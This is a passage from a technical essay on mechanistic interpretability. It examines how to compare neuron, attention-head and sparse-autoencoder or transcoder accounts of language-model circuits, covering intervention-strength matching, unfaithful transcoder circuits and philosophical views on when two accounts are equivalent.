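| Equal length at each position | between 0.021 and 0.181 | 0.014 |
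| Equal output KL | 0.021 | 0.061 |
| Equal KL without the two answers | 0.029 | 0.183 |

On an earlier set of Llama sentences, the reference patch typically changed the logit difference by about 3.3, so a gap of 0.181 matters only when the two verbs are nearly tied. But a researcher who matched total length and counted switches could have concluded that the choice of code affects which sentences the features control, a conclusion that the results with output matching don't support.

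The gender column has a different winner. The two codes' patches pointed in almost the same direction but distributed their length differently over the words, and a single factor can't correct that difference. This result is weaker because only 24 of the 42 eligible inputs could be matched at every position and there is no confidence interval. It still makes it hard to argue that any one control is right for every comparison.

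### Does matching the outputs assume the answer?

Output matching did best on agreement, but its success may be partly circular. The experiment is meant to test whether two interventions have the same effect on the answer, and output matching adjusts one of them until the outputs are equally far from the original.

An extreme case shows the problem. Suppose a model can produce only two words and gives "is" a probability of 0.6 and "are" 0.4. The reference intervention swaps these probabilities, for a KL divergence of about 0.081. Any other intervention that raises the probability of "are" and has the same divergence must also give 0.4 and 0.6, whatever units it uses, so the gap would be zero by construction.

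A real model also assigns probability to many other words, so two interventions can have the same divergence but different effects on the verb. Zhang and colleagues showed this in Gemma 2 9B with a random group of six features. They weakened the patch for the agreement features until its KL divergence matched the random group's, at about 0.001. The agreement features then moved the verb's logit difference by 0.730, and the random features moved it by 0.098. They matched the divergences on 25 of 34 inputs, and neither patch was strong enough to change any answers.

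Another of their experiments makes the circularity look more serious. They constructed codes whose patches had the same length as the reference at every word but pointed as far away from it as they could manage without worsening the reconstruction. In Gemma 2 9B, the mean gap was 0.752 logits, and the two codes disagreed about a switch on 77 of 478 inputs. Output matching reduced the gap to 0.028 and the disagreements to 8. It had almost erased a difference that the experimenters had built in, mostly by making the weaker patch longer. (On a further 26 inputs, the search found no matching strength, and the gaps there were larger to begin with.)

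An obvious fix is to remove the two answers, "is" and "are", from the vocabulary, rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to 1, and match the KL divergence of what is left. On the new Llama inputs, this did almost as well as full matching, but it lost two switches that full matching had preserved. On 40 gender inputs, it did worse than no rescaling, raising the mean gap from 0.089 to 0.139.

The full divergence has three parts, which help to explain this:

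$$D_{\text{KL}} = K_M + p_A K_A + (1 - p_A) K_R.$$

$p_A$ is the total probability that the intact model gives the two answers. $K_M$ measures the change in that total, $K_A$ the change in how it is split between the two answers, and $K_R$ the change among all other words. Excluding the answers equalises only $K_R$, so $K_A$ can still vary. In the gender test, the part for other words moved closer to the reference, while the part for the answers moved further away. Excluding the answers doesn't fully remove the circularity either, because words such as "was" and "were" also show whether the subject is singular or plural.

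Both versions also require running the altered model on the test input before choosing the strength, so neither can be used to predict the result in advance. Zhang and colleagues tried using other sentences to choose a single factor instead. For the constructed codes in Gemma 2 9B, this reduced the mean gap only from 0.876 to 0.704, and the gap grew on 216 of 346 inputs.

Zhang and colleagues therefore treat output matching as a diagnostic. If two interventions still have different effects after matching, strength alone doesn't explain the difference. If the difference disappears, we learn much less, because the matching may have removed it. They also stress that a code can agree with the encoder's and still be wrong.

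### From two codes to two vocabularies

Except in the test against a random group, each of these comparisons kept the dictionary and the group of features fixed, so both patches were mixtures of the same few directions at the same layer. An account based on attention heads and one based on SAE features may have no directions or layers in common, and ablating a head may change several words at once. An experimenter can still scale each patch until the outputs move equally far, but the result may not test either account, because a claim about what happens without a head implies little about what happens when someone subtracts its output two and a half times. Some of the constructed codes matched only at strengths like this, which, as Zhang and colleagues note, may take the activations outside their usual range.

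Comparing effects at several intervention strengths would be more convincing than matching the interventions at only one. If one account's units have a larger effect on the verb at every level of KL divergence, the ranking doesn't depend on which level the experimenter picked. If the ranking changes between levels, there may be no general answer to which units matter more.

Counting units raises the same problem. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split a small language model's weight matrices into simple pieces and compared these with transcoder features. They found no straightforward equivalence, because a cross-layer feature writes to many layers while each piece belongs to a single matrix. They therefore counted active units per module, per reconstructed MLP, and by the number of parameters involved. By all three measures, their method preserved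 the model's performance better at a given count, but this advantage disappeared when they trained the methods on matching objectives, so it was partly due to differences in training.

### What a learned vocabulary leaves out

Attention heads and neurons are parts of the network, but SAE features only approximate its activations, and the SAE's error term affects how strong an intervention is. Suppose an activation is $(5,3)$. One feature contributes $(4,0)$, another contributes $(0,2)$, and the error is $(1,1)$. There are two ways to ablate the second feature:

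- Subtract its contribution and keep the error, which gives $(5,1)$.
- Run the model on the SAE's reconstruction without that feature, which gives $(4,0)$.

The first method makes a change of length 2. The second makes a change of length about 3.2, and part of its effect comes from deleting the SAE's reconstruction error. A researcher who used the second method could therefore attribute to the feature an effect that came from something the SAE's features don't capture.

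Zhang and colleagues kept the SAE's reconstruction error in place and also excluded sentences on which the reconstruction noticeably changed the model's output. Of 1,984 sentence pairs written for Gemma 2 9B, only 337 passed this check and the others at that stage, including a check that the model answered correctly. Excluding these sentences makes the comparison cleaner, but the results then describe only cases where the SAE already works well.

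*What Is the Functional Role of SAE Errors* explains that researchers usually add an *error node* to a circuit made of features, to represent the part of the model's activations that the features don't capture. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) use error nodes in *Circuit Tracing* to build *attribution graphs*, which trace how features contribute to one another and to the output on a single prompt. They first replace a model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder. They tested an 18-layer model on prompts that excluded easy ones, and the version with their largest transcoder produced the same next word as the original on about half of them.

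To study a particular prompt, they build a *local replacement model*. It adds back the transcoder's errors on that prompt. Like the replacement model in RelP, it freezes the attention patterns (how much each head takes from each earlier word) and the normalisation divisors at their original values. Its activations and output then match the original model's exactly.

The corrections guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence for the graph. An error node affects later features but has no inputs, so the graph can't explain how the network computed that part. The graph also can't explain the attention patterns, because they are frozen. In the agreement example, a graph could show that a head carried the plural signal from "secretaries" to the last word before the verb, but not why the head attended to "secretaries". Ameisen and colleagues suspect that this matters in one of their examples, where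 the model forms an acronym from the name of an invented organisation. The word "National" has little influence in the graph, perhaps because it mainly affects where heads attend.

Freezing attention also changes what an intervention does. Suppressing a feature in the local replacement model leaves attention unchanged, but in the original model it may cause later heads to attend to different words. Ameisen and colleagues therefore check their graphs by perturbing the original model, and the results generally agreed qualitatively with the graphs, with some deviations. An effect calculated with frozen attention isn't comparable with the effect of removing a head from the original model, even if the two changes to the activations have the same length.

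### The same answers by another route

A replacement model that matches the original's outputs without these corrections passes a more meaningful test, but it may still compute them differently. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* reports that a replacement model agreed with the original on 98.7 percent of tokens, and concludes from this that poor decomposition cannot explain a missing circuit. That conclusion is too strong. Bushnaq and colleagues call good reconstruction necessary but not sufficient, and two toy models show why.

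In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) trained transcoders on a network that takes the absolute value of each input separately. The training data repeated one input, which had 1 in the first three places and 0 elsewhere. The transcoder learned a feature for that whole input, although the network processes that input like any other. Training for sparsity favours this feature because it replaces three others.

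For instance, suppose a feature responds to the amount by which the sum of the first three inputs exceeds 2, and writes that amount to all three outputs. On $(1,1,1)$ it gives $(1,1,1)$, which is correct. On $(0.9,1,1)$ it gives $(0.9,0.9,0.9)$, while the network gives $(0.9,1,1)$, so a small change to one input reveals the difference. As a remedy, Olah proposes penalising a transcoder when its outputs respond to small input changes differently from the network's. In the toy model this penalty removed the memorised feature, though he describes the work as very preliminary.

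In *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026), Lange and colleagues describe a transcoder that skips a whole step. They built a two-layer network to compute "(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)" from inputs of 1 or −1. The first layer has four neurons, where ReLU replaces negative values with zero:

$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1).$$

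The second layer has one neuron, $i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$. It is positive only if both XORs are true.

The cross-layer transcoder reproduced every value on all 16 inputs, but none of its second-layer features was active. Its first-layer features worked like a lookup table, with one feature for each of the four input combinations that make the whole expression true. These features wrote the final answer directly. A per-layer transcoder, whose features can write only to their own layer, did learn the second step.

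An intervention between the layers can distinguish the two accounts, which ordinary inputs can't do. When $a$ and $c$ are 1 and $b$ and $d$ are −1, both $e$ and $g$ are 1, so $i$ is 1. Forcing $e$ to 0 lowers the network's $i$ to 0, but the cross-layer transcoder's output stays at 1 because none of its active features read $e$.

Lange and colleagues argue that the usual sparsity penalty encourages such shortcuts. Once a feature is active, writing to more layers adds little to the penalty, because the penalty depends on the joint length of all the vectors the feature writes. Four vectors of length 1 from one feature count as $\sqrt{4} = 2$, while four separate features with one such vector each count as 4. They suggest summing the lengths of the vectors instead. A commenter who had tried this while training on Qwen 3 models reported little difference in how active features were spread over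 the layers, so the incentive may have other causes.

The evidence from language models is less direct. In GPT-2 Small, the cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while jointly trained per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, the two methods gave conflicting accounts of how the model continues the MIT software licence with the word "sell". In the per-layer account, the model combined general features for lists of present-tense verbs with some memorised details, while in the cross-layer account it seemed to rely on memorisation alone. Steering the verb features changed the prediction to "selling" and had a similar effect on an invented licence, which supports the per-layer account. But Lange and colleagues concede that nobody knows the true mechanism and that the cross-layer account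 could be right.

Commenters questioned whether the shortcut matters. One cared about unfaithful circuits only if they lead to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and suggested testing the toy transcoder on values other than 1 and −1. Lange liked the test but objected to defining faithfulness by correct predictions, since two models could multiply any numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by long multiplication. Another commenter asked whether the circuit matters if a single layer can do the whole task. Lange replied that the transcoder is supposed to teach us how the original solved the task, and the original used two steps. In the toy network, both sides could accept the intervention on $e$ as a test. A skipped step matters for predicting the effects of changes inside the model, even if the two versions agree on every input.

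### The greater-than task in neurons and in features

*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, compares a feature account with an established component account on the Greater-Than task, which uses sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Hanna, Liu and Variengien had found in 2023 that certain MLP neurons in GPT-2 Small promote years later than the given year and suppress earlier ones. Dunefsky and colleagues had also studied this circuit with per-layer transcoders.

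Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder on the same model and used the 1711 sentence to select influential features. They then varied the starting year and calculated each feature's direct contribution to the logit of every possible end year. This contribution is the dot product of the vector the feature writes, summed over layers, with the vector the model uses to score that end year.

The accounts broadly agree that many of the most influential features are in later layers, promote large numbers and suppress small ones. On ordinary text, these features tend to be active just before a larger number.

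Analysing neurons and analysing features lead to different accounts of how the model compares years. The neurons' contributions depend clearly on the starting year. The feature with the most influence on the answer "18" mostly promotes years after 60 whatever the starting year is, so it promotes 62 even when the starting year is 90. Other features are much narrower, including one that contributes only when the starting year is 11. Some features have no clear counterpart among the neurons, such as one that promotes even years after odd ones and is also active before the second half of pairs like "pros and cons".

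Some of these differences may come from the procedure. Goodfire selected features from a single prompt, while the earlier study combined many prompts. Goodfire acknowledges that averaging might have produced a cleaner circuit. The transcoder's token accuracy is also only 59 percent, so the feature for 11 could be a real special case in GPT-2 or an artefact of the transcoder, like Olah's memorised input.

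The model's outputs didn't show which account was right, because many narrow features can add up to the same preference for later years as a few broad neurons. Goodfire report the features' contributions to the logits but no interventions on the features. Suppressing the feature for 11 wouldn't distinguish the accounts either. That feature contributes nothing for other starting years, so any direct damage would be confined to 1711 under both accounts.

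Changing the MLPs' input would be more informative. An experimenter could blend the activations from the 1711 sentence with those from a 1740 sentence in different proportions, and use each account to predict how GPT-2's preferences should change. The preferences should shift abruptly, as one feature turns off and another turns on, if GPT-2 relies on special cases, and more gradually if it relies on broad neurons. Some blends might fall outside the model's normal range, so small steps away from real sentences would be the safest test. Both accounts would be tested on the same change, measured in neither account's units, so the experimenter would not need to match the strength of two interventions.

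## Whether two accounts are rivals or translations of each other

The blending experiment on GPT-2 assumes that the neuron account and the feature account of Greater-Than can't both be right. If both predicted the same result for every blend, they might describe the same mechanism in different units. Researchers need to know whether the accounts contradict each other, because a test that doesn't distinguish between them has failed only if they do.

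### Three ways to differ over agreement

Two accounts of a model can be the same claim in different units. Suppose a model that handles subject-verb agreement has a layer with two neurons, whose activations are $n_1$ and $n_2$. One researcher describes the neurons. Another describes the same layer with a plural-subject feature A along $(1,1)$ and an unrelated feature B along $(1,-1)$. Then $n_1 = A + B$ and $n_2 = A - B$, so the activations determine the feature values and vice versa. For example, activations of $(5,1)$ mean that A is 3 and B is 2. The descriptions can't conflict, because every statement in one has an exact counterpart in the other.

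The two accounts can still get different scores in an ablation test. Setting A to zero leaves B at 2 and gives the neurons the values $(2,-2)$. Setting the first neuron to zero gives $(0,1)$, so A is 0.5 and B is −0.5. These are different experiments, so a gap in faithfulness doesn't show that the accounts disagree about the network.

The three-step algorithm for agreement and the circuit that Yao and colleagues found in pythia-1b are compatible accounts at different levels of detail, because the circuit's neurons and attention head appear to carry out the algorithm's steps. Both accounts predict the same verb on ordinary sentences, so they should tie there. The algorithm could still be right if the circuit account were wrong, since two other heads carried the grammatical number earlier in training.

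**Contradictory claims about components.** Suppose one researcher claims that the head in layer 13 of the finished pythia-1b carries the number to the verb. Another claims that the two heads in layer 15 carry it and that the layer 13 head has no effect. At least one is wrong, and patching the layer 13 head would show whether it has an effect. But if the second researcher drops the claim about layer 13, the two accounts no longer conflict, because the number could travel by both routes.

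*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses the term *overdetermination* for cases like this, where several mechanisms are each enough to produce the behaviour. It distinguishes them from *underspecification*, where several explanations fit the data and the data don't show which one describes a real mechanism. More targeted interventions help with overdetermination, while restricting the allowed explanations helps with underspecification.

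Méloux and colleagues counted thousands of incompatible explanations in tiny networks. They would call two accounts incompatible if they put the same algorithm in different parts of the network. That standard is right for researchers who each claim to have found the only circuit, but too strict for those who claim only to have found one possible circuit, so some of the explanations counted may be compatible.

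### Equivalence through shared implementations

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) defines two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. A network implements an interpretation if the interpretation is an accurate causal abstraction of the network. This definition does not require translating one interpretation into the other.

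Equivalence requires more than both accounts being true of one network. The XOR network with two hidden layers implements both account A (with variables P and Q) and account B (with R and S). But if each variable needs its own neuron, a network whose only hidden neurons hold P and Q implements account A and not account B, so the accounts are not equivalent.

Trained networks rarely match an interpretation exactly, so Sun and Toneva also define a distance between two interpretations $A_1$ and $A_2$:

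$$d_{\text{interp}}(A_1, A_2) = d_H\big(\Pi_1^{-1}(A_1),\, \Pi_2^{-1}(A_2)\big).$$

Here $\Pi_i^{-1}(A_i)$ is the set of implementations of $A_i$ under the permitted alignment maps, and $d_H$ is the Hausdorff distance, the furthest that any member of either set lies from the other set. The result depends on which maps are permitted. If all maps are permitted, then by the theorem of Sutter and colleagues almost any network that solves the task implements almost any algorithm for it, so the definition no longer distinguishes between algorithms.

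Nobody can list all the implementations, so Sun and Toneva's procedure, *Congruity*, samples them. It starts with two models and a circuit for each, then makes variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit, which shouldn't affect the interpretation. It measures the distance between two variants by fitting linear maps between their hidden activations in both directions and taking the remaining error.

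Each round makes two comparisons. One checks whether a variant of the first model is at least as close to its sibling (another variant of the same model) as to a variant of the second model. The other does the same starting from the second model. If the sibling is at least as close in $s$ comparisons over $n$ rounds, the score is

$$\text{Congruity} = 1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|.$$

When the two models' variants are interchangeable, siblings win about half of the comparisons, so $s/n$ is about 1 and the score is close to 1. When siblings always win, $s/n$ is 2 and the score is 0. If they win three-quarters of the time, the score is 0.5.

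Adding the two directions can hide a difference. Suppose the first model's variants form a tight cluster in the middle of a wide cloud of the second model's variants. Siblings could then win every comparison from the first model's side and lose every one from the second's, giving a perfect score of 1. Reporting the two directions separately would reveal the difference.

### What the procedure detected

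Sun and Toneva first tested models with known algorithms on deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six programs, four that sort the list and two that count, and turned each into 100 transformers. All 600 models were at least 96 percent accurate, so their outputs barely distinguish them. Congruity was high between models with the same program, averaged 0.43 among the four sorting programs, and averaged 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. The score therefore also reflects how similar two algorithms are.

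Sun and Toneva then used IOI, the task of completing a sentence with the right name. Earlier studies had found one circuit in GPT-2 Small and Medium and a different one in Pythia models of several sizes. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. These scores agree with the earlier studies, but the families also differ in architecture and training data, which could lower the score between them even if their algorithms were the same. Two pairs of models from different families scored higher than expected, and Sun and Toneva are unsure why.

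A third experiment compared two tasks in GPT-2, predicting the next word and naming a word's part of speech. Congruity was 0.48 over all words. It was significantly higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, which Sun and Toneva expected to depend mostly on syntax. Articles and prepositions scored no differently from the average. Because unselected text scores near 0.5, a moderate score is hard to interpret without a control.

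These experiments all compare models or tasks, and none compares a neuron account with an SAE account of the same model, although the definition could cover that case. An experimenter could make one group of variants by altering the neurons that the first account leaves out, and another by altering the features that the second leaves out. If the activations don't distinguish the groups, that is some evidence that the accounts are equivalent. Linear maps are useful here because they ignore rotations, such as the one between the two neurons and features A and B. But if one kind of alteration changes the activations more, the score may reflect that difference in strength. The procedure also depends on knowing which components are outside the circuit, so an error in the original account would carry over into the variants.

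### One decomposition or several

Sun and Toneva's definition requires a researcher to choose a level of abstraction first. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue that no level is the only correct one. They object to the aim of "carving neural networks at their joints", a phrase from a review of the field, because it assumes a network has one natural set of parts whatever we want to explain.

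Williams and colleagues draw their main argument from other sciences. A neuroscientist can treat a nerve cell's firing as one step in a larger mechanism, then explain the firing by the opening and closing of ion channels. Neither description is more real, and which one matters depends on the question. They want researchers to judge decompositions of a neural network in the same way, by how well they support causal understanding, prediction and intervention. A decomposition that is good for controlling outputs may be less useful for detecting deception.

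They apply this to *feature splitting*, where a larger SAE replaces one broad feature with several narrow ones. Researchers often treat this as a problem because they can't tell which SAE is right, but if no size is uniquely right, they don't need to decide which one is.

The ion channel example supports keeping accounts at different levels, but it helps less with neurons and SAE features, because neither is part of the other. For these cases Williams and colleagues rely on *explanatory pluralism*, the view that understanding often requires several models that cut across one another and serve different aims. This is plausible when the aims differ, but different aims could not make both claims about the head in layer 13 true.

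### The search for a model's own units

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes mechanistic interpretability as a kind of *scientific realism*, because the field aims to discover the one true algorithm, though the paper itself favours a pragmatic view. A true account is easy to get if it doesn't have to be useful. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that a full record of the network's computation on an input always explains the output and proves that the network produces it. Realists want a more compact account, written in the features that the network learned during training.

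Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue mathematically that such features would be unique. They assume that a model builds every activation vector from a list of $M$ features, using at most $K$ at a time. They also assume that the features can be read back from the vector and that the inputs are varied enough. Under these conditions, no other list can describe the vectors exactly with fewer than $K$ features per input. A list of fewer than $M$ features needs at least $2K$ of them for some input.

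In one example, someone sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree". To describe a tree on its own, this person also needs a word such as "nosidewalk". This vocabulary has two words, as many as "tree" and "sidewalk", but describing a tree on its own now takes both words instead of one.

The theory also predicts that SAEs of different sizes should find many of the same features. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on two models that turn texts into vectors. In the SAEs with roughly 4,000 features, about 70 percent of the features had a match in all five larger sizes. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59 percent of their features, while principal components mostly shared none and never more than 15 percent. In some cases, a broad feature became harder to find as the SAE grew, then returned in a still larger one.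 This suggests that feature splitting can be a temporary effect of an SAE's size, which is evidence against treating every size as equally good.

These results support realism about features more than the usual accounts of feature splitting do, but the theorem doesn't show that its assumptions hold. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that it can't prove that atomic features exist. Agreement between SAEs also doesn't show that a model computes with the shared features, or that they are better units than neurons. Other researchers have found apparently interpretable SAE features in transformers with random weights. A useful control would measure how many features persist across SAE sizes in an untrained model.

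### Using an account without believing in its units

In 1980, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed *constructive empiricism*, the view that science aims for theories that are *empirically adequate*, meaning right about everything observable. On this view, we can accept a theory without believing what it implies about things we can't observe. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply this view to SAEs. A researcher can use a plural-subject feature to predict and change a model's verbs without claiming that the feature is one of the model's own concepts.

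What counts as unobservable is less clear in a neural network, since researchers can read and change every activation. An empirically adequate account should therefore correctly predict the results of internal interventions as well as the outputs on ordinary sentences. An account that predicts both still leaves open whether the direction it identifies really *represents* the subject's number.

Joshi and colleagues give an example of how a useful account can differ from a true one. A simple classifier can read parts of speech from the activations of the language model BERT with high accuracy. But when researchers removed various properties from the activations, they found no correlation between how easily a classifier could read a property and how much BERT's predictions depended on it. The classifier is useful for reading parts of speech, but its accuracy doesn't show that BERT relies on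 them.

The paper proposes that researchers match each claim to the evidence it needs. It uses three levels from computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation, and the table applies these levels to agreement.

| Level | Claim about an attention head | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Its output is correlated with the subject's number | Activations on ordinary sentences |
| Intervention | Changing its output changes the verb on average | Ablation or patching over many sentences |
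| Counterfactual | On this sentence, a different output would have changed the verb | The same sentence under the alternative, with everything else specified |

Evidence at one level doesn't justify a claim at the next. The counterfactual level is easier to reach with neural networks than in medicine, because an experimenter can run the same sentence again with one activation changed. But even after a successful run, the experimenter still has to rule out other routes before claiming that the head is the only one.

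Joshi and colleagues checked 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence allowed. They rated the claims partly by verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers may use loosely, so the finding doesn't mean half the claims were wrong.

They don't think usefulness alone is enough, because a feature that works in one test may fail in another if the first test didn't rule out the relevant alternatives. They compare this to two iron filings that look and weigh the same, but one is magnetised, and only a magnet shows the difference. Whether two accounts tie likewise depends on which experiments researchers have tried.

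### What a translation looks like in physics

People sometimes compare equally good accounts of a network to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics. Both describe the motion of the same systems. The Lagrangian version uses position $q$ and velocity $v$, while the Hamiltonian version uses position and momentum $p$. The *Legendre transformation* converts one description into the other:

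$$(q, v) \mapsto \left(q, \frac{\partial L}{\partial v}\right),$$

where $L$ is the Lagrangian, which for simple systems is kinetic minus potential energy. For a mass of 2 on a spring, $L = v^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}kq^2$, where $k$ is the spring's stiffness, so $p = 2v$. A velocity of 3 becomes a momentum of 6, and dividing by 2 recovers the velocity. *Methods of Differential Geometry in Classical Field Theories* (2014) shows that when the transformation is smoothly invertible everywhere, it also converts each version's equations of motion into the other's.

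Philosophers disagree about whether Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics are the same theory. Bradley (2025) notes that an existing proof of their equivalence covers only systems with an invertible transformation, which excludes gauge theories, and argues for a way to extend it. Curiel (2011), in *Classical Mechanics Is Lagrangian; It Is Not Hamiltonian*, argues against the usual view that the two are equivalent. He holds that they use different geometrical structures and that the Lagrangian one fits classical systems better. North (2019), in *Formulations of Classical Mechanics*, suggests that their mathematical and metaphysical differences may make them distinct theories.

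Two circuits with equal faithfulness usually have much less in common. Equal scores mean that they preserve a similar share of the output, but they don't provide a rule for converting one into the other. Such a rule would have to cover interventions as well as ordinary activations. Changing a unit in one account and then translating should give the same result as translating first and making the corresponding change in the other. The two neurons and features A and B pass this test.

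Nobody has shown that the 200-neuron agreement circuit and a circuit of SAE features are translations of each other. An SAE computes its features from a complete activation vector, which those 200 neurons don't provide. Recovering the original vector from the features also requires the SAE's error term. Researchers could still test for an approximate translation by using each circuit's activations to predict the other's, on new sentences and after new interventions. Success in both directions would be much better evidence of equivalence than two equal scores.

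### How each position reads a tie

Suppose a neuron circuit and an SAE circuit for agreement have passed every test equally well. A realist, who believes that a model has its own units, would say more work is needed to find out whether the circuits translate into each other or at least one is wrong or incomplete. Realists would have reason to doubt this belief if SAEs of different sizes kept finding unrelated features in language models. They should also worry about the tiny networks in which researchers have checked every circuit and still found several good explanations.

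A pluralist can accept the tie, and might keep the neuron circuit for editing the model and the SAE circuit for explaining it to other people. The case for keeping both would weaken if one turned out to be better for prediction, control and explanation alike.

A constructive empiricist would accept either circuit for the purposes it serves and wouldn't infer from the tie that its units are real. If one circuit correctly predicted the result of an intervention and the other didn't, that would be a reason to drop the second, especially if the researchers had made both predictions in advance. But it wouldn't show that the first circuit's units are the ones the model actually uses.
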